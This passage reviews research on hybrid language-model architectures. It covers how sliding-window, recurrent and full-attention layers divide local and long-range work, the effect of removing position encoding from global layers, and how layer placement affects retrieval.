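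Even shorter ranges need not worsen a model's average prediction. In *Sliding Window Recurrences for Sequence Models*, Secrieru, Brixi and colleagues (2025) replaced window attention with a recurrence that works in blocks of 16 tokens and passes information only from one block to the next. Their hybrids with 1 billion parameters matched the perplexity of ordinary Transformers, but this is only weak evidence about retrieval.

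### Position information from the local layers

If window layers handle the order of nearby words, full-attention layers may not need position encoding. Qiao and colleagues removed RoPE from the full-attention layers of their 128-token hybrid and kept it in the window layers. At 0.66 billion parameters, the RULER score at 16,000 tokens rose from 46.1 to 52.9, and the average score on short tasks stayed at 41.3. A model with full attention and RoPE in every layer scored 47.2 on RULER at the same length.

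NoPE's whole gain came from the eight tests that involve finding hidden items, where the average rose from 65.9 to 82.3. When the model had to return several values for one key, its score rose from 44 to 86. On the other five tests, which include following variables, finding common words and answering questions, the average fell from 14.5 to 5.8. Most of that fall came from the test of finding the most frequent words, where the score dropped from 35.0 to 0.5. The smaller model also lost more than half of its score on that test, so the loss is probably not due to chance in a single run.

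A full-attention layer with NoPE has no direct measure of distance between tokens. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, explain how window layers can provide one. Suppose a window layer averages the last W tokens evenly, and the values it averages are unrelated to one another. Two positions that are d apart then share W − d of the W values, so the similarity of their outputs is

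1 − d/W, or 0 once d exceeds W

With a window of 128 tokens, the outputs at neighbouring positions have a similarity of 0.99, which falls to 0.5 at 64 positions apart and to 0 at 128 or more. Nearby tokens therefore have similar vectors, and a later full-attention head can learn query and key matrices that use this similarity to give recent text higher attention scores.

Full attention alone provides a much weaker signal. At position 8,000, an even average over all the text so far has a similarity of 0.992 to the same average taken 128 positions earlier, which is almost as high as its similarity to the average at the adjacent position. The signal weakens further as the text gets longer, whereas the signal from a window depends only on the window size W.

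Dawes and colleagues found the predicted pattern in models with 120 and 350 million parameters. Nearby vectors were already similar before training and became more so during it. Attention scores in the NoPE layers were not clearly higher for recent tokens at first, but became so early in training. Shorter windows produced a stronger pattern in the residual stream and a lower loss.

The link between the last two results is uncertain. When the window layers had RoPE, window length made little difference to the preference in the attention scores, but models with shorter windows still had lower loss. Some of the benefit of short windows could instead come from the extra training they give the full-attention layers. The evidence for a link is stronger in models with no position encoding in any layer, where long windows led to erratic attention scores and a collapse in performance. This would be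 expected if the windows were the main source of information about order.

Using NoPE in the full-attention layers is also not enough by itself for a model to handle texts longer than those it was trained on. None of the hybrids in the RAttention experiments used RoPE in their full-attention layers, yet the one with plain 2,048-token windows scored 73.5 on RULER at 4,000 tokens and only 6.9 at 8,000. This might be because windows that long give only a weak signal of order, but the experiments did not test that.

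A mathematical result gives another reason to combine global and local attention. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) studies which sets of symbol sequences a Transformer with fixed numerical precision can recognise, by matching each kind of attention to a logic for describing sequences. Global attention corresponds to a logic with the operator "at some earlier position", and attention to the single previous token adds the operator "at the previous position".

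In sequences of the letters a, b and c, the operator that represents full attention can express that an a occurs somewhere before a b. It cannot express that some b comes directly after an a, because a c might stand between them. A fixed window can check whether a b directly follows an a, but not whether an a occurred arbitrarily far back. A model with both kinds of attention can therefore recognise more patterns than a model with only one.

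The largest gain comes from a window of one previous token, and Li and Cotterell also got their best predictions with that window in a preliminary test on a small Wikipedia collection. The proof concerns what a network can represent, not what training will find, so it does not show that one token is the best window for a large model. It does help explain how a hybrid with very short windows can equal or beat a model with full attention in every layer.

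### Full attention beside recurrent layers

Recurrent layers may change the full-attention layers in a different way. In *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared four hybrids containing recurrent layers with similar models that have none. The full-attention layers in the hybrids put a larger share of their attention on the most recent tokens. This pattern held across models, languages and layers.

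This is compatible with the finding that full attention handles long-range context. A recurrent state is poor at picking out one exact token, even a nearby one, so the few full-attention layers may have to do precise local lookups as well as distant ones. A few retrieval heads could still fetch all the distant information the model uses while most attention stays local.

The measurement is also open to doubt because it uses raw attention weights, which attention sinks can distort. At least one of the hybrids, Qwen3.5, uses gated attention designed to avoid sinks. Avoiding sinks would by itself leave a larger share of attention for recent text, which could explain part of Qwen3.5's apparent shift.

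If the shift comes from precise local lookups, window layers should not cause it, because they use softmax and can do such lookups themselves. The evidence is indirect. Bandarkar and colleagues examined two sliding-window hybrids by measuring how similar the models' vectors are for a sentence and its translation. In recurrent hybrids, this similarity changed abruptly around full-attention layers, especially the first. In the sliding-window hybrids, it changed as smoothly as in ordinary models. One of the sliding-window hybrids, OLMo-3, was also compared with a recurrent hybrid. If the attention result holds for that pair, full attention is more local beside recurrent layers than beside window layers.

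### Depth or architecture

The classifier results of Qiao and colleagues suggest that a layer's role depends on which layers have full attention as well as on its depth. In the network with full attention everywhere, layer 10 made the largest difference, raising classifier accuracy by 48 points. In all six hybrids, layer 10 had a window or a recurrent state, and accuracy fell at that layer. Nearby full-attention layers, at 7, 9, 11 or 13, retrieved the number instead.

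Accuracy stayed below 30% through layer 6 in every hybrid, even though the hybrids also had full attention in layers 1, 3 and 5. This agrees with the placement experiments of Bae and colleagues, and with the idea that a query needs several layers to form. Each model was trained only once and tested on one simple kind of question, so the exact depths may not generalize.

A layer's role also depends on the layers around it. In the models of Cabannes and colleagues, Gated DeltaNet layers carried enough information for retrieval at up to 16,000 tokens when combined with short-window attention layers. They kept little from beyond the last few thousand tokens when combined with full-attention layers, because the full-attention layers could retrieve distant information more precisely.

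A full-attention layer can also be useful for local work. Bandarkar and colleagues converted three quarters of the layers in Qwen3-4B to Gated DeltaNet and trained the result to imitate the original on text in 27 languages. All four layouts that kept full attention in the first layer had a loss 0.045 to 0.050 nats above the original model's, compared with 0.071 for the usual layout, which begins with three recurrent layers. The training sequences had only 1,024 tokens, so long-range retrieval cannot explain the improvement. It was largest in languages such as Telugu and Burmese, and the researchers suspect that the first layer helps to join fragments of words.

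The architecture probably determines which layers use distant context, among those deep enough to do so. Designers can choose fairly freely among those layers, provided that the model trains with the chosen layout from the start and for long enough.
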